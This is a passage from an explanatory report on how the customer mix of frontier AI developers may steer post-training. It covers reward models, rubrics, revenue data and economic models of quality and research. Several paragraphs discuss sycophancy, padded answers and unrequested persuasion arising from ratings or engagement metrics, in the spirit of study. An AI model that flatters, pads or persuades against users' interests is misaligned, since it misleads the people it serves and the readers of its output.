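# How the composition of paying customers shapes what frontier models are trained to do

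## Where in the making of a model could customers have an influence?

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their day, such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. They produce text, computer code and other output on request. Their developers earn money from individuals who subscribe to chat services, employers who buy access for their staff, software firms that pay to run a model inside their own products, and some advertisers who pay to appear alongside a chatbot's answers. A developer's customer mix is the share of its revenue that comes from each of these groups.

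The mix of paying customers could affect how a model behaves. A company that earns most of its money from programmers has an obvious reason to make its model better at programming. A company that earns money from marketing work, or from the time people spend in a chat window, might have a reason to train a model that persuades, pads its answers or flatters. Either effect would have to come from some decision in training, so it helps to know the steps of training and who decides what at each one.

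### From raw text to a finished model

Training starts with pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in an enormous body of text. The resulting base model has absorbed a lot of knowledge but does not reliably answer questions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook on the later stages of training, shows how a base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 continued the opening words of a sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006. The model gave George W. Bush's name, then continued with state governors, executive orders and facts about the calendar. A model with further training gave the name and the dates of Bush's two terms, then stopped.

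That further training is called post-training, and it sets how a model behaves as a product. Commercial decisions can also most easily influence the model at this stage. Post-training is faster and cheaper than pretraining, and Lambert describes it as the quickest place to add a new feature. If the feature succeeds there, developers move it into earlier stages.

Customers' spending could influence which examples developers choose for instruction tuning, in which a model trains on requests paired with good answers. This is usually the first step in teaching a base model to respond to requests. If a marketer asks a base model for an 80-word description of a steel water bottle, it might continue the request with a page of shipping terms, even though it has seen many product descriptions. OpenAI's InstructGPT, the 2022 model that set the pattern for later recipes, used roughly 10,000 examples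 for instruction tuning. Tülu 3, an openly documented model from 2024, used about a million, most of them written by other models. Developers have to decide how many of these examples are product descriptions and how many are programming problems or questions about homework.

The next ingredient is preference data, which are records of which of several answers a judge preferred. For the water bottle, the model might produce a plain draft that sticks to the 12 hours and a vivid draft that promises ice-cold drinks all weekend. The judge may be a contractor, a user who clicks a thumbs-up button, or another AI model. According to Lambert, professional workforces generate the data for the most popular models, and developers buy it under contracts in which buyer and vendor agree on detailed instructions. A small contract might run for six weeks and cost about $500,000. The choice of judge matters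 because a marketer might pick the vivid draft, while a shopper who has been let down by a lukewarm drink would pick the plain one.

Developers cannot ask a person about every answer a model writes in training, so they train a second model to predict the judges' choices. This is the reward model. It reads a request and an answer and returns a single number, the score *r*. The standard version assumes that the chance of a judge preferring one answer depends only on the gap between two scores:

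$$P(\text{vivid preferred to plain}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_{\text{vivid}} - r_{\text{plain}})}}$$

Two drafts with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being chosen. A gap of 1 gives the higher-scoring draft about a 73% chance, and a gap of 2 about 88%. Training adjusts the reward model's scores to make the judges' recorded choices as probable as possible. If judges chose the vivid draft in 73 of 100 such comparisons, the gap would settle near 1. The score doesn't include the judges' reasons, so enthusiasm for good prose and indifference to a false claim about the weekend produce the same number.

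The developer then uses both models in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The language model writes several answers to each request, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Over many rounds, a mild preference among the judges can become a strong tendency in the model. Known results include wordiness and sycophancy, which means telling users what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy or their interests. Lambert traces sycophancy to failings in human judges that labelling instructions often do not cover. It can therefore appear even when the developer has no commercial interest in flattery.

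Some tasks can be scored without anyone's opinion. A program can test whether code runs correctly or whether a sum is right, and a score from such an automatic check is called a verifiable reward. Lambert and colleagues coined the name "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" in *Tulu 3* (2024). The model tries a problem many times, the program scores each attempt, and training strengthens whatever led to the successful ones. The Mellum 2 team used only this method for its reinforcement learning. According to the *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026), every request in the training set had an unambiguous check, so the team did not need a reward model and avoided the noise that comes with one.

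This method suits the water bottle description badly, because a program can check that it has 80 words and includes the figure of 12 hours, but not whether it is any good. Developers increasingly handle such open-ended tasks with rubrics, which *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes as explicit criteria that a judge model marks one by one and combines into a single score. A rubric for the bottle might include the lines "makes no claim beyond the facts supplied" and "would make a reader want to buy". Whoever writes the rubric and weights those two lines decides how the model will trade honesty against salesmanship, and may have a particular customer in mind.

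### Who sets the tasks and the tests

Models now do much of this practice in training environments, which are simulated workplaces with a set of tasks and a grader. For the research group Epoch AI, Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at AI developers and at the start-ups that build these environments. Mathematics and coding came first, but interviewees now saw strong growth in office work, such as filing an expense report, building a pivot table, or updating customer records in sales software. One founder said that developers "index very heavily on what's valuable and what is quantifiable". The main difficulty in interpreting this evidence is that a task can attract attention because it has a market or because it is easy to grade, and both are true of coding. Mathematics is easy to grade but has a less obvious market, and it was still among the first domains, though one interviewee thought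 that work on it might be shrinking.

OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), a disclosure for the European Union, states that experienced professionals helped create data representing real knowledge work. It does not give the mix of professions, so the data might contain hundreds of examples similar to a marketer's request, or none.

Newer training recipes make the choice of domains more explicit. Several developers first train separate specialist models, then train one final model to reproduce all their skills. Lambert reports nine specialists for Kimi K3 and more than ten each for DeepSeek V4 and Nemotron 3 Ultra. A developer that works this way has to choose which domains get a specialist, and having many paying customers in a domain is a reason to include it.

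Evaluations guide training as well as measuring its results. Staff try a change, test the model on a few chosen evaluations, and keep the change if scores rise, which is called hillclimbing. Many of these evaluations are private. Anthropic lists the areas in which it tested Claude Opus 5, including software engineering, mathematical and scientific reasoning, computer use, professional work and healthcare. It reports the largest gains in coding, computer use and long knowledge-work tasks, all of which businesses buy. Writing a product description would fall under professional work, if the tests cover it at all.

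A developer can also serve two versions of a model to different users and compare the results in an A/B test. Which version wins depends on the metric. Suppose a marketer asks for a bottle description, and one version writes it and stops, while the other also praises the marketer's taste and offers five more drafts. The first version might win on the number of tasks finished, but the second would almost certainly win on the number of messages sent. If the developer used the message count to decide which version to release, it would ship the more engaging model even though nobody had asked for flattery.

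All these decisions depend on how a company divides its staff and computing power. *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?* (Denain and Hutcheson, 2026) reports that sales and related work made up 31% of Anthropic's open roles in March 2026, up from 17% a year earlier, and 28% of OpenAI's, up from 18%. Research accounted for 12% of open roles at Anthropic and 7% at OpenAI. Vacancies are weak evidence of how existing staff are divided, and salespeople do not train models. The share of vacancies for technical staff who help customers use AI may be more relevant, because people in these jobs learn where a model fails a client. That share rose from 5% to 11% at Anthropic and from 11% to 17% at OpenAI. Job postings cannot show whether these employees' reports reach the people who choose training tasks.

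Developers spend more on the computing used to train a model on a task than on buying the task. Barber and Denain heard prices of $200 to $2,000 for a typical training task, and cite an estimate that a developer spends about $2,400 on computing for each task in training. Buying tasks in a field is therefore weak evidence that a developer gives that field priority. The hours of computing devoted to each field would be much better evidence, but developers seldom publish them.

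### User, payer, builder, advertiser

"The customer" can mean four parties. The user is anyone who talks to a model. The payer is the person or organisation that gets the bill. The builder is a business that puts a model in its own product and gives it standing instructions on how to behave. The advertiser pays for a share of the user's attention. A freelance marketer with a personal subscription is both user and payer, but often the roles belong to different people who want different things.

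If the marketer is an employee, they may want twenty drafts to choose from, while their employer, if it pays by the amount of text, would prefer one draft that works. Or the marketer may be using a "write my listing" button that an online marketplace has built on another company's model. The marketplace would like to keep its sellers, so it may not welcome a frank answer about whether the bottle would sell better on a rival site. On a free chatbot, a packaging firm might advertise beside the conversation. The firm wants the marketer to click on its ad, while the marketer wants to finish the listing.

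OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains the company's public framework for model behaviour, which ranks instructions from OpenAI, from businesses that build on its models (which OpenAI calls developers) and from users. Developers and users can change many defaults, such as tone, but cannot override the hard safety rules. The ranking does not include payers or advertisers as such. Advertisers could still influence the model through OpenAI's own decisions, and in January 2026 the company announced tests of advertising to Americans on the free and $8-a-month versions of ChatGPT. According to NYU Stern's *OpenAI’s New Business Model* (2026), OpenAI promised to label the advertisements and keep them separate from the answers, and advertisers would receive only aggregate performance figures.

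Users can also influence a model through their data, separately from any money they pay. OpenAI states in its summary for GPT-6 Astra that it may train on individuals' interactions with ChatGPT and with Codex, its coding product, subject to their privacy settings and opt-outs. A person who pays nothing can therefore affect the next model through what they type. A large client can affect it by adding to OpenAI's budget, even if none of the client's text is used for training.

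The shoppers who read the description belong to none of the four groups. If a model writes copy that misleads them, it may still serve the marketer very well.

### A weak claim and a strong one

The claim that customers shape training has a weak form and a strong form, which need different evidence. In the weak form, revenue affects which skills developers work on. In the strong form, revenue makes models more persuasive, wordy or habit-forming against the interests of their users. The weak form could be true even if the strong form is false. For example, a developer might improve a model's spreadsheet skills because banks pay for them, and the only effect on users would be better spreadsheets.

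Timing could help establish the weak form. If a group's share of revenue rises first, and the training tasks, tests and job openings related to its work increase afterwards, revenue is a plausible cause. Comparing developers would help more, because if revenue matters, companies with different customers should increasingly differ in what their models do well. If they all pursue the same skills regardless of who pays them, a common cause is more likely, such as the ease of checking code or the usefulness of coding to the developers' own researchers. Internal planning documents could settle particular cases, but few are public.

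The strong form is harder to prove because it requires a change in behaviour, harm to users and a link to revenue. A long answer isn't evidence by itself, because the user may have wanted one. A persuasive product description isn't either, because the marketer asked for it, and any harm to shoppers would be a serious but separate matter. Comparing the same model before and after a round of training on users' ratings or usage data would give better evidence, if the comparison measured sycophancy, length and unrequested persuasion and checked whether users were better off afterwards. It still wouldn't establish the link to revenue, since ordinary judges reward flattery and length without any commercial pressure. That link could come from a record showing that a company kept a change that raised usage or sales, knowing that it made answers worse.

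In its framework, OpenAI publicly states its intention to optimise answers for user benefit "and not revenue or non-beneficial time-on-site". It also acknowledges that training can inadvertently teach behaviour at odds with the framework, so a developer could make this commitment sincerely and still train a model that breaks it. Outsiders have little means of checking whether the commitment is met. Lambert notes that, as of mid-2026, the public literature had barely explored character training, the part of post-training that sets a model's personality, and that the methods used can instil any trait, good or bad.

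## Who pays for frontier models, and who uses them?

The worry that revenue pushes training towards persuasion and sheer volume of text can rest on the premise that marketers, content creators and programmers supply most of the money. Developers do not report revenue by the customer's profession, so outsiders can check this only roughly, using company accounts, a survey of what businesses buy, and several counts of what people ask models to do.

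### Anthropic's large accounts

Anthropic had to publish detailed accounts when it prepared to list its shares in late 2026. It took in $17 billion of revenue in the third quarter, compared with $11.6 billion in the previous three months and only $1.4 billion in the same quarter of 2025, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. Revenue for the first nine months was $33.2 billion, thirteen times the figure for the same months of 2025, according to the Associated Press's *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026).

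Most of this money comes from metered use, where the customer pays for each token a model reads or writes. Metered use brought in $26.3 billion over the nine months, or 79% of revenue, and subscriptions brought in $6.9 billion, or 21%, according to *Anthropic*, a profile by the research firm Sacra that draws on the filing. Subscriptions include business use as well as consumer use, since a self-employed programmer on a $200-a-month plan counts as a subscriber, and so does an office worker whose employer pays for a seat. Before the filing, an analyst in Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money* put the business share at roughly 80%.

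The filing gives more detail on customer size. More than 11,900 customers each generated at least $100,000 in revenue in the twelve months to the end of September. Together they paid $26.1 billion, or 74% of revenue, according to Sacra, an average of about $2.2 million each. Some 40 million smaller customers supplied the other 26%, an average of roughly $230 each over the year. The large customers include some "prosumers" (individuals who buy a product for serious or professional use) as well as organisations, as Rijo (2026) noted in *Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO with $16.3bn in first-half revenue*.

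Revenue is concentrated even among the large accounts. More than 1,900 customers paid over $1 million and about 250 paid over $10 million, according to Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*. About 10,000 customers paid between $100,000 and $1 million, so together they paid at most about $10 billion. That leaves at least about $16 billion, or some 45% of the year's revenue, from the roughly 1,900 customers above $1 million.

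*Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus* (Fried, 2026) reports that Anthropic's five largest customers supplied about 25% of its nine-month revenue, or about $8.3 billion, although no single customer exceeded 10%. According to Sacra, customers outside the top five generated 79% of third-quarter revenue. If the top five were the same companies throughout, their share fell from about 29% in the first half to 21% in the third quarter, so Anthropic has become less dependent on them. Each still spends enough for Anthropic to listen to its requests.

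Claude Code's revenue is the most direct evidence of how much of the money spent on frontier models comes from programmers. Claude Code is Anthropic's coding agent, which plans, writes and tests code over many steps. When Anthropic announced a funding round in February 2026, it put Claude Code's run rate (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) at $2.5 billion and its total run rate at $14 billion, so Claude Code made up about 18%. Coding as a whole probably brought in a good deal more, because other companies build coding tools on Claude and their payments are not part of Claude Code's revenue. Most of the year's growth came after February, so the share may since have risen or fallen.

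Employees who don't write code bring in much less revenue. Those who use Claude Enterprise, the version for large organisations, spend under $75 a month on average, according to *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says* (Rijo, 2026). At that rate, a company with a hundred such employees would pay less than $90,000 a year for them, too little to count among the 11,900 large customers. Rijo, who writes for a marketing trade publication, also notes that the prospectus never mentions marketers or advertising. Marketing departments fall under its general description of "non-technical teams" that have adopted Claude.

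This mix could change. Anthropic reported net revenue retention of about 900%, so customers from a year earlier were spending about nine times as much. Much of the growth therefore came from existing customers, many of whom had started small. In *Anthropic’s IPO* (2026), Lorica warned against assuming that later customers will behave like the first ones. Software developers took up AI with unusual enthusiasm, and a company that can produce software more cheaply may decide to build more of it, whereas an insurer that processes claims faster still has the same number of claims. If Lorica is right, programmers could remain the heaviest spenders for some time even as other professions adopt the same tools.

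### OpenAI's subscribers, businesses and advertisers

OpenAI is still private, so its figures come from investor calls and leaks. Its revenue reached $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, nearly 50% more than in the second, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026). The company told investors that its run rate was roughly $50 billion at the end of September, according to Dina's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (2026).

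Anthropic's $17 billion and OpenAI's $10 billion are not quite comparable, because Anthropic includes the full value of sales made through cloud partners, while OpenAI counts only its own share of some partner sales. If a bank bought $100 of model use through a cloud company that kept $20, Anthropic would record $100 under its method and OpenAI would record $80 under its own. Cloud marketplaces run by Amazon, Google and Microsoft accounted for 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of the year, by Lorica's figures. If that proportion held in the third quarter and the clouds kept a hypothetical 20%, using OpenAI's method would reduce Anthropic's total by about $1.6 billion, which would still leave it well ahead of OpenAI's.

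Consumers supplied about 60% of OpenAI's revenue at the start of 2026 and businesses 40%. On 14 August, its finance chief, Sarah Friar, told shareholders that business revenue had overtaken consumer revenue, which the company had not expected until the end of the year. This comes from IT之家's *7月环比增32%，弗莱尔称OpenAI企业业务收入已超消费者业务* (2026), a Chinese account of a CNBC report.

In November Friar described the split between businesses and consumers as half and half. *OpenAI第三季度营收预计增长50%，达到100亿美元* (杨, 2026), which relays a Wall Street Journal interview, reports that business revenue had doubled from one quarter to the next while consumer revenue had grown by 20%. If each group brought in $5 billion in the third quarter, businesses would have paid about $2.5 billion in the second and consumers about $4.2 billion. Those amounts add up to OpenAI's second-quarter revenue of $6.7 billion and imply that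 the business share rose from under 40% to about 50% in three months.

Friar attributed the business growth to products for coding and cybersecurity and to assistants that work inside companies. *OpenAI Valuation Nears $1.4T as Revenue Hits $10B* (Blake, 2026) also lists coding agents among the causes. OpenAI has not published a revenue figure for coding, so it is unclear whether programmers account for most of its business revenue or only for much of the recent increase.

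Among consumers, a minority pays for everyone else. By 杨's account, OpenAI has more than 100 million subscribers and about 1.2 billion weekly users, so roughly eleven in twelve users pay nothing. Its consumer revenue of about $5 billion a quarter comes to around $17 a month per subscriber, which is plausible given its plans at $8 and $20 a month.

Advertising contributes little revenue so far. In August 2026, OpenAI's advertising business had a run rate of about $1 billion, out of a company total above $40 billion. That is at most about 2.5% of revenue, or perhaps 5% of the half that comes from consumers. It amounts to less than a dollar a year for each person who uses ChatGPT without paying, although OpenAI earns more than that per person who sees ads. OpenAI announced its first advertising tests only in January, so the current share is a poor guide to the share in 2028.

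### Google, Meta and xAI

The other large American developers reveal less, because each belongs to a company that earns its money in other ways. Advertising brings in most of the revenue of Alphabet, Google's parent, and nearly all of Meta's. Both companies report revenue by line of business, such as advertising or cloud computing, and don't list model revenue separately. A shoe shop that buys ads in Google's search results may help fund Gemini without buying access to it. Google's Gemini app passed 1 billion monthly users in August 2026, according to Sacra, and Google can also build Gemini into its search engine, office software, phones and browser.

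Google also earns money from its rival Anthropic, whose commitment to Google's cloud had reached about $121.3 billion by November, as Rijo reported. So does Elon Musk's SpaceX, which now includes xAI, the maker of the Grok models. Anthropic expects its payments to SpaceX for computing power to reach $3.1 billion a month, according to Fried, though either side can cancel with 90 days' notice. At that rate, SpaceX would collect about $37 billion a year.

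For these three developers, the link between customers and training is hard to study from revenue. A parent company with a large advertising business can pay for a model for years before the model's users matter financially, and it may want the model mainly to protect its existing business. Advertisers may therefore matter more at Google and Meta than at OpenAI, even though the attention has gone to OpenAI's chatbot advertising.

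### What businesses buy AI for

The best breakdown of spending by type of work comes from Menlo Ventures, a venture capital firm that surveyed about 500 American business decision-makers for its 2025 report on generative AI in companies. Menlo estimated that businesses spent $37 billion on generative AI that year, including about $7.3 billion on departmental tools, its term for software made for one kind of work. Coding tools made up about $4 billion (55%) of this departmental spending, and marketing tools about $660 million (9%).

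Menlo benefits if people believe the coding market is large, because it invests in Anthropic, which is especially strong in coding. But the lead is too big for a modest bias to explain, and it is consistent with what Anthropic and OpenAI have since reported about their own growth. The survey has other limits that matter more than this bias.

Departmental tools make up only a fifth of the total. Menlo counted another $8.4 billion for general tools, such as company-wide subscriptions to a chat assistant, and marketers use those too. If marketing departments accounted for a quarter of that spending, which seems generous, their total including departmental tools would be about $2.8 billion. That is still well short of the $4 billion for coding tools, which doesn't include programmers' share of the general tools.

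The survey also measures what businesses pay for applications, and only part of that money reaches model developers. A marketing tool might charge $50 a month and spend a dollar or two of it on a model. Coding agents use far more tokens, so their makers probably pass on a larger share of their revenue. If so, the gap between coding and marketing would be wider in model developers' revenue than in Menlo's estimate.

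A survey of businesses leaves out most independent creators. OpenAI and Anthropic count a novelist, video maker or freelance copywriter on a $20 plan as an ordinary subscriber. These creators' total spending could be significant, but no published figure separates it from that of students or hobbyists. The estimates are also a year old, and the market has changed a lot since then. Anthropic earned seven times as much in the first nine months of 2026 as in all of 2025.

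### What people ask models to do

Chat users have different priorities from business buyers. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), by Chatterji, Cunningham, Deming and colleagues, some of them at OpenAI, covers about 1.1 million messages sent between May 2024 and June 2025. A language model sorted the messages into categories so no researcher had to read them. By June 2025, 73% of messages were unrelated to paid work, up from 53% a year earlier. Programming accounted for only 4.2% of messages in the sample.

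Writing was much more common, at about 24% of all messages and 40% of work messages. In about two thirds of writing requests, users asked ChatGPT to edit, translate or otherwise change text they had supplied. Requests for fiction made up 1.4% of all messages, and games and role play 0.4%.

The study has no category for marketing copy. A marketer who pastes in a product description and asks for a livelier version would count under editing, as would a student polishing an essay, so marketing could be a large or small part of the writing category. The sample also covered only personal accounts of adults who had not opted out of sharing their data for training. It excluded business accounts and software that calls OpenAI's models directly, where much of the professional coding takes place, so it is weak evidence of what OpenAI's business customers do.

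Anthropic's users are more technical. Its recurring study, the Economic Index, matches samples of Claude conversations to occupational tasks. In the September 2025 edition, computing and mathematical tasks, mostly coding, made up 36% of conversations in the Claude app and 44% of requests through the API, which lets customers' own software send requests to a model. Creating marketing materials, the closest available measure of marketing copy, accounted for 4.7% of API requests, about a ninth of the share for computing and mathematical tasks.

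The March 2026 edition showed personal use growing from 35% of conversations in the Claude app in November 2025 to 42% in February 2026, while coursework fell from 19% to 12%. This was partly because programmers were moving their work from the chat window to agents and the API, so a falling share of coding in the app doesn't necessarily mean that Anthropic is doing less business with programmers. The Index's API sample covers only customers who connect to Anthropic directly, so it excludes sales through cloud marketplaces, which bring in nearly half of revenue.

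OpenRouter is a service that passes requests from software builders to hundreds of models made by different companies. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah, Clark and colleagues, 2025) analysed more than 100 trillion tokens of its traffic and classified a small sample of the requests by topic. Programming grew from about 11% of tokens in early 2025 to more than half by the end of the year. Role play made up about half of the tokens sent to open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. People who want interactive fiction evidently use models a great deal, but many of them choose models that earn little or nothing for OpenAI and Anthropic.

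OpenRouter attracts developers who like to switch between models, and a large company with its own contract has less reason to use it. Its figures also count tokens, and Sacra notes OpenRouter's caution that token volume does not directly correspond to requests, users or spending.

These studies disagree largely because they measure use in different units. Claude Opus 5.5 costs $4 per million tokens read and $20 per million tokens written. A marketer who sends 300 tokens of instructions and gets back an 80-word bottle description of about 120 tokens would pay about a third of a cent. A programmer whose coding agent reads 2 million tokens of code and test results and writes 50,000 tokens to fix a fault would pay $9 before any discount for repeated input. A study that counts requests gives the two people equal weight, but the programmer's request brings in about 2,500 times as much revenue.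 Writing can therefore be one of the most popular uses of AI and still supply a small part of metered revenue.

### How well the premise holds up

The table shows spending and usage side by side for each group. The percentages in a row have different denominators, so they cannot be added or averaged.

| Group or purpose | Share of money | Share of use |
|---|---|---|
| Coding | 55% of departmental AI spending (Menlo, 2025); Claude Code alone about 18% of Anthropic's run rate (February 2026) | 4% of personal ChatGPT messages (2024–25); 36% of Claude app conversations and 44% of direct API requests (2025); over half of OpenRouter tokens (late 2025) |
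| Marketing | 9% of departmental AI spending (Menlo, 2025) | About 5% of Anthropic's direct API requests (2025); no separate count for ChatGPT |
| Creative writing | No separate figure | 1.4% of personal ChatGPT messages for fiction; about half of OpenRouter's open-weight tokens for role play |
| Personal use | Consumers: about half of OpenAI's revenue (third quarter of 2026), including work done on personal accounts | 73% of personal ChatGPT messages (June 2025); 42% of Claude app conversations (February 2026) |
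| Advertisers | At most about 2.5% of OpenAI's revenue (August 2026) | Not users |

Programmers are the largest professional group identifiable in the spending figures, and they matter most at Anthropic. Whether they supply a majority of Anthropic's or OpenAI's revenue is unknown. Marketers are a much smaller source, at about a sixth of what businesses spend on coding tools. The evidence for creators as a source of revenue is the weakest, because nobody has published what they spend and fiction is a tiny part of ChatGPT use.

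The premise also leaves out ordinary subscribers, who supply close to half of OpenAI's revenue and use ChatGPT largely for advice, information and help with everyday writing. They have no particular interest in advertising copy, but they can cancel any month. If commercial pressure makes ChatGPT more flattering or harder to stop using, that pressure more likely comes from OpenAI's wish to keep these subscribers than from marketing departments.

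## Why would a developer favour some customers over others in training?

A subscriber who can cancel any month could leave a developer much sooner than a company that has built its software around the developer's model, even if both pay the same amount. Long before language models existed, economists studied how such differences affect what firms make and which research they fund. Their results help predict which customers a developer would favour when a change to a model helps some and harms others.

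### The customer who might leave

In 1975 the economist Michael Spence analysed how a monopolist chooses the quality of its product when every buyer gets the same version at the same price. The answer depends on the marginal buyers, for whom the product is only just worth its price. Zhang (2012), in *201 Notes*, a set of class notes from the University of Chicago, writes out the result. For a given number of buyers *N*, the firm improves its product until

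$$N \times v_{\text{marginal}} = c$$

Here *v* is the average value that marginal buyers place on a little more quality, and *c* is the cost of providing it. A planner who cared about everyone's welfare would replace *v* with the average value across all buyers.

A firm has reason to favour marginal buyers over loyal ones because marginal buyers limit the price it can charge. When the product improves, the firm can raise its price only by what the improvement is worth to marginal buyers, because they leave if it charges more. Loyal buyers may value the improvement far more, but they pay the same price, so the firm cannot charge for that extra value.

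Suppose a chat service has 90 devoted subscribers and 10 who are close to cancelling. A better memory for past conversations would be worth $5 a month to each devoted subscriber and $1 to each of the others, or $460 in total. The service could raise its price by $1 and earn an extra $100 a month. If the feature cost $200 a month to run, the service wouldn't build it.

Suppose a chattier tone would be worth $5 a month to each of the 10 waverers and $1 to each devoted subscriber. The service could raise its price by $5 and earn an extra $500 a month, although the change is worth only $140 to subscribers in total. It would pay $200 a month to make this change, and each devoted subscriber would be $4 a month worse off but stay anyway. If the service kept its price fixed, the waverers would still matter most, because only people close to leaving or joining would change their minds.

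Whether this raises or lowers quality depends on which customers are closest to leaving. Zhang gives the example of a newspaper whose better-educated readers value the articles more but also dislike the advertising more. The readers closest to giving up the paper are then the least educated, who mind the advertising least, so the paper carries too much of it. If the publisher instead paid people to take the paper, the best-educated readers would be the first to refuse, and it would carry too little advertising. A chat service would therefore have a reason to train for flattery only if the users deciding whether to stay liked flattery more than its loyal users did, and they might well be the ones who find it irritating.

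Frontier developers also have rivals, and competition can change the result. *Quality Overprovision in Cable Television Markets* (Crawford, Shcherbakov and Shum, 2019) estimates that American cable companies offered quality 23% to 55% above the socially best level between 1997 and 2006. Customers would have preferred smaller, cheaper bundles of channels. The cause was competition from high-end satellite television. Without it, the cable companies would have offered quality below the socially best level. They plausibly designed their bundles for the customers who might have switched to satellite.

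### Research follows expected sales

A developer also has to decide which new skills are worth the cost of training. In *Directed Technical Change*, Acemoglu (2002) identified two forces that steer research into new technology. The price effect favours technology for scarce resources, because the goods they produce are expensive, and the market size effect favours technology that many people can use. Both could apply to AI. Skilled programmers are expensive, so a tool for them is valuable, but many more office workers need help with email.

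Acemoglu and Linn (2004), in *Market Size in Innovation*, worked out the market size effect for drugs. In their model, the company with the best drug of a given kind earns a yearly profit π until a rival invents a better one. If better drugs arrive at a rate of *n* a year and the interest rate is *r*, owning the best drug is worth π/(r + n). Companies keep adding research until a dollar spent on it brings in a dollar of expected value. If each dollar yields new drugs at a rate δ, this happens when

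$$n = \delta\pi - r$$

In the model, profit (π) is a fixed fraction of sales, so doubling the market roughly doubles the rate of new drugs when the interest rate (*r*) is low. Doubling δ has the same effect. If δπ is less than *r*, nobody does the research.

Testing this is difficult because a good drug creates its own market, so sales and innovation would rise together even if companies ignored sales. Acemoglu and Linn avoided the problem by using changes in the age of the American population. As the baby boom generation aged, the market shrank for drugs taken mostly by young people and grew for those taken by middle-aged people, for reasons unrelated to scientific progress. A potential market 1% larger brought about 4% more new non-generic drugs. It also went with about 4% more actual sales, so innovation grew roughly in proportion to sales. Some of the additional drugs may have been less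 useful than the earlier ones.

The result makes it plausible that developers train more for customers who are likely to spend more. It also shows why the size of the coding market is weak evidence of this by itself. Code is easy to grade, so δ is high for coding, and developers might have concentrated on it even if programmers had spent no more than anyone else. Good coding models also created much of their own demand. AI has no obvious equivalent of the baby boom that would separate these causes.

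Expected sales can matter more than current ones. A drug typically takes 10 to 15 years to go from research to approval, and Acemoglu and Linn found that pharmaceutical research responded to changes in the market 10 to 20 years ahead. Post-training takes far less time, but a developer could still train a model for accountants before many accountants pay for it. The developer's current customer mix would then be a poor guide to its training priorities.

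### Work that is hard to measure

Even if a developer knows which customers it wants to please, it may have trouble rewarding the right work. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, studied an employer who wants a worker to do two tasks but can measure only one of them. Their example is a teacher who should teach both basic skills, which appear on standardised tests, and higher-order thinking, which does not. The best bonus for each unit of measured work is

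$$\alpha = \frac{B_1 - B_2\,(C_{12}/C_{22})}{1 + r\sigma^2\,(C_{11} - C_{12}^2/C_{22})}$$

*B*₁ is the value to the employer of a little more of the measured task, and *B*₂ is the same for the unmeasured task. The *C* terms describe how the worker's cost of effort changes as they do more of each task. The ratio *C*₁₂/*C*₂₂ is the most important part, because it gives how much unmeasured work the worker drops for each additional unit of measured work. In the denominator, *r* is now the worker's dislike of risk and σ² is the error in the measurement. An increase in either reduces the bonus. If the measurement is exact, the denominator is 1.

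Suppose a unit of either kind of teaching is worth $10 to the school and the tests are exact. If basic skills did not compete with higher-order thinking for the teacher's effort, the best bonus would be $10. If each additional unit of basic skills displaced half a unit of thinking, the best bonus would fall to $5. If teaching basic skills made thinking easier to teach, so that each additional unit of basic skills added half a unit of thinking, the best bonus would rise to $15.

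Sometimes it is best to offer no bonus. Holmstrom and Milgrom describe a homeowner who can easily check whether a builder finishes on time but not whether the builder pays attention to detail. If the job is worthless without that attention, and the builder will do a reasonable amount of careful work for a fixed fee, a bonus for finishing on time does only harm.

The analogy with training is imperfect, since a model does not divide a limited working day between tasks. But a developer's staff and computing power are limited, and training strengthens whatever raises the score. If managers judge a team by the share of coding problems its model solves, the team has little reason to work on whether the model writes honest product descriptions for marketers, or to check that another programmer could maintain its code. Relying on such scores can therefore favour programmers over other customers and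 still neglect some of what programmers want.

Holmstrom and Milgrom also found that an employer should put the easily measured tasks in one job and the rest in another. Training separate specialist models has a similar advantage, because the developer can train a coding specialist against automatic tests without making a writing specialist's prose worse. Some of the conflict between coding and writing may return when the developer combines the models.

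### Ratings, revenue and willingness to switch

An example with invented numbers shows how much the choice of weights can matter. A developer has three groups of customers and must choose between two new versions of its model, A and B. The last two columns show how much each version would change quality for each group.

| Group | Share of ratings | Share of revenue | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
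| Chat users | 85% | 10% | +4 | −1 |
| Marketers | 5% | 15% | +2 | 0 |
| Coders | 10% | 75% | 0 | +3 |

If the developer gives every rating equal weight, A scores 0.85 × 4 + 0.05 × 2 + 0.10 × 0 = 3.5. B scores −0.85 + 0 + 0.30 = −0.55, so the developer releases A. This happens because chat users supply most of the ratings, and it doesn't require anyone to decide that chat users are more important.

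If the developer weights each group by revenue instead, A scores 0.4 + 0.3 + 0 = 0.7 and B scores −0.1 + 0 + 2.25 = 2.15. B now scores much higher, although it makes the model worse for the largest group of users.

Now suppose the coders have built their tools around this developer's models and rarely switch. The developer will receive most of their money whichever version it releases, so it multiplies their revenue weight by 0.1, from 0.75 to 0.075. A still scores 0.7, but B falls to −0.1 + 0.225 = 0.125, and A wins again. With these numbers, B stays ahead only if the coders keep more than about 36% of their original weight. A group's influence therefore depends on its willingness to switch as well as its share of revenue.

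Veiga, Weyl and White (2017), in *Multidimensional Platform Design*, give a more general version of this idea. Many platforms cannot charge each kind of user a different price, so they design features that attract the most valuable users. What they call the sorting effect of a feature is

$$\text{sorting effect} = M \times \text{cov}(\text{liking for the feature},\ \text{value to the firm})$$

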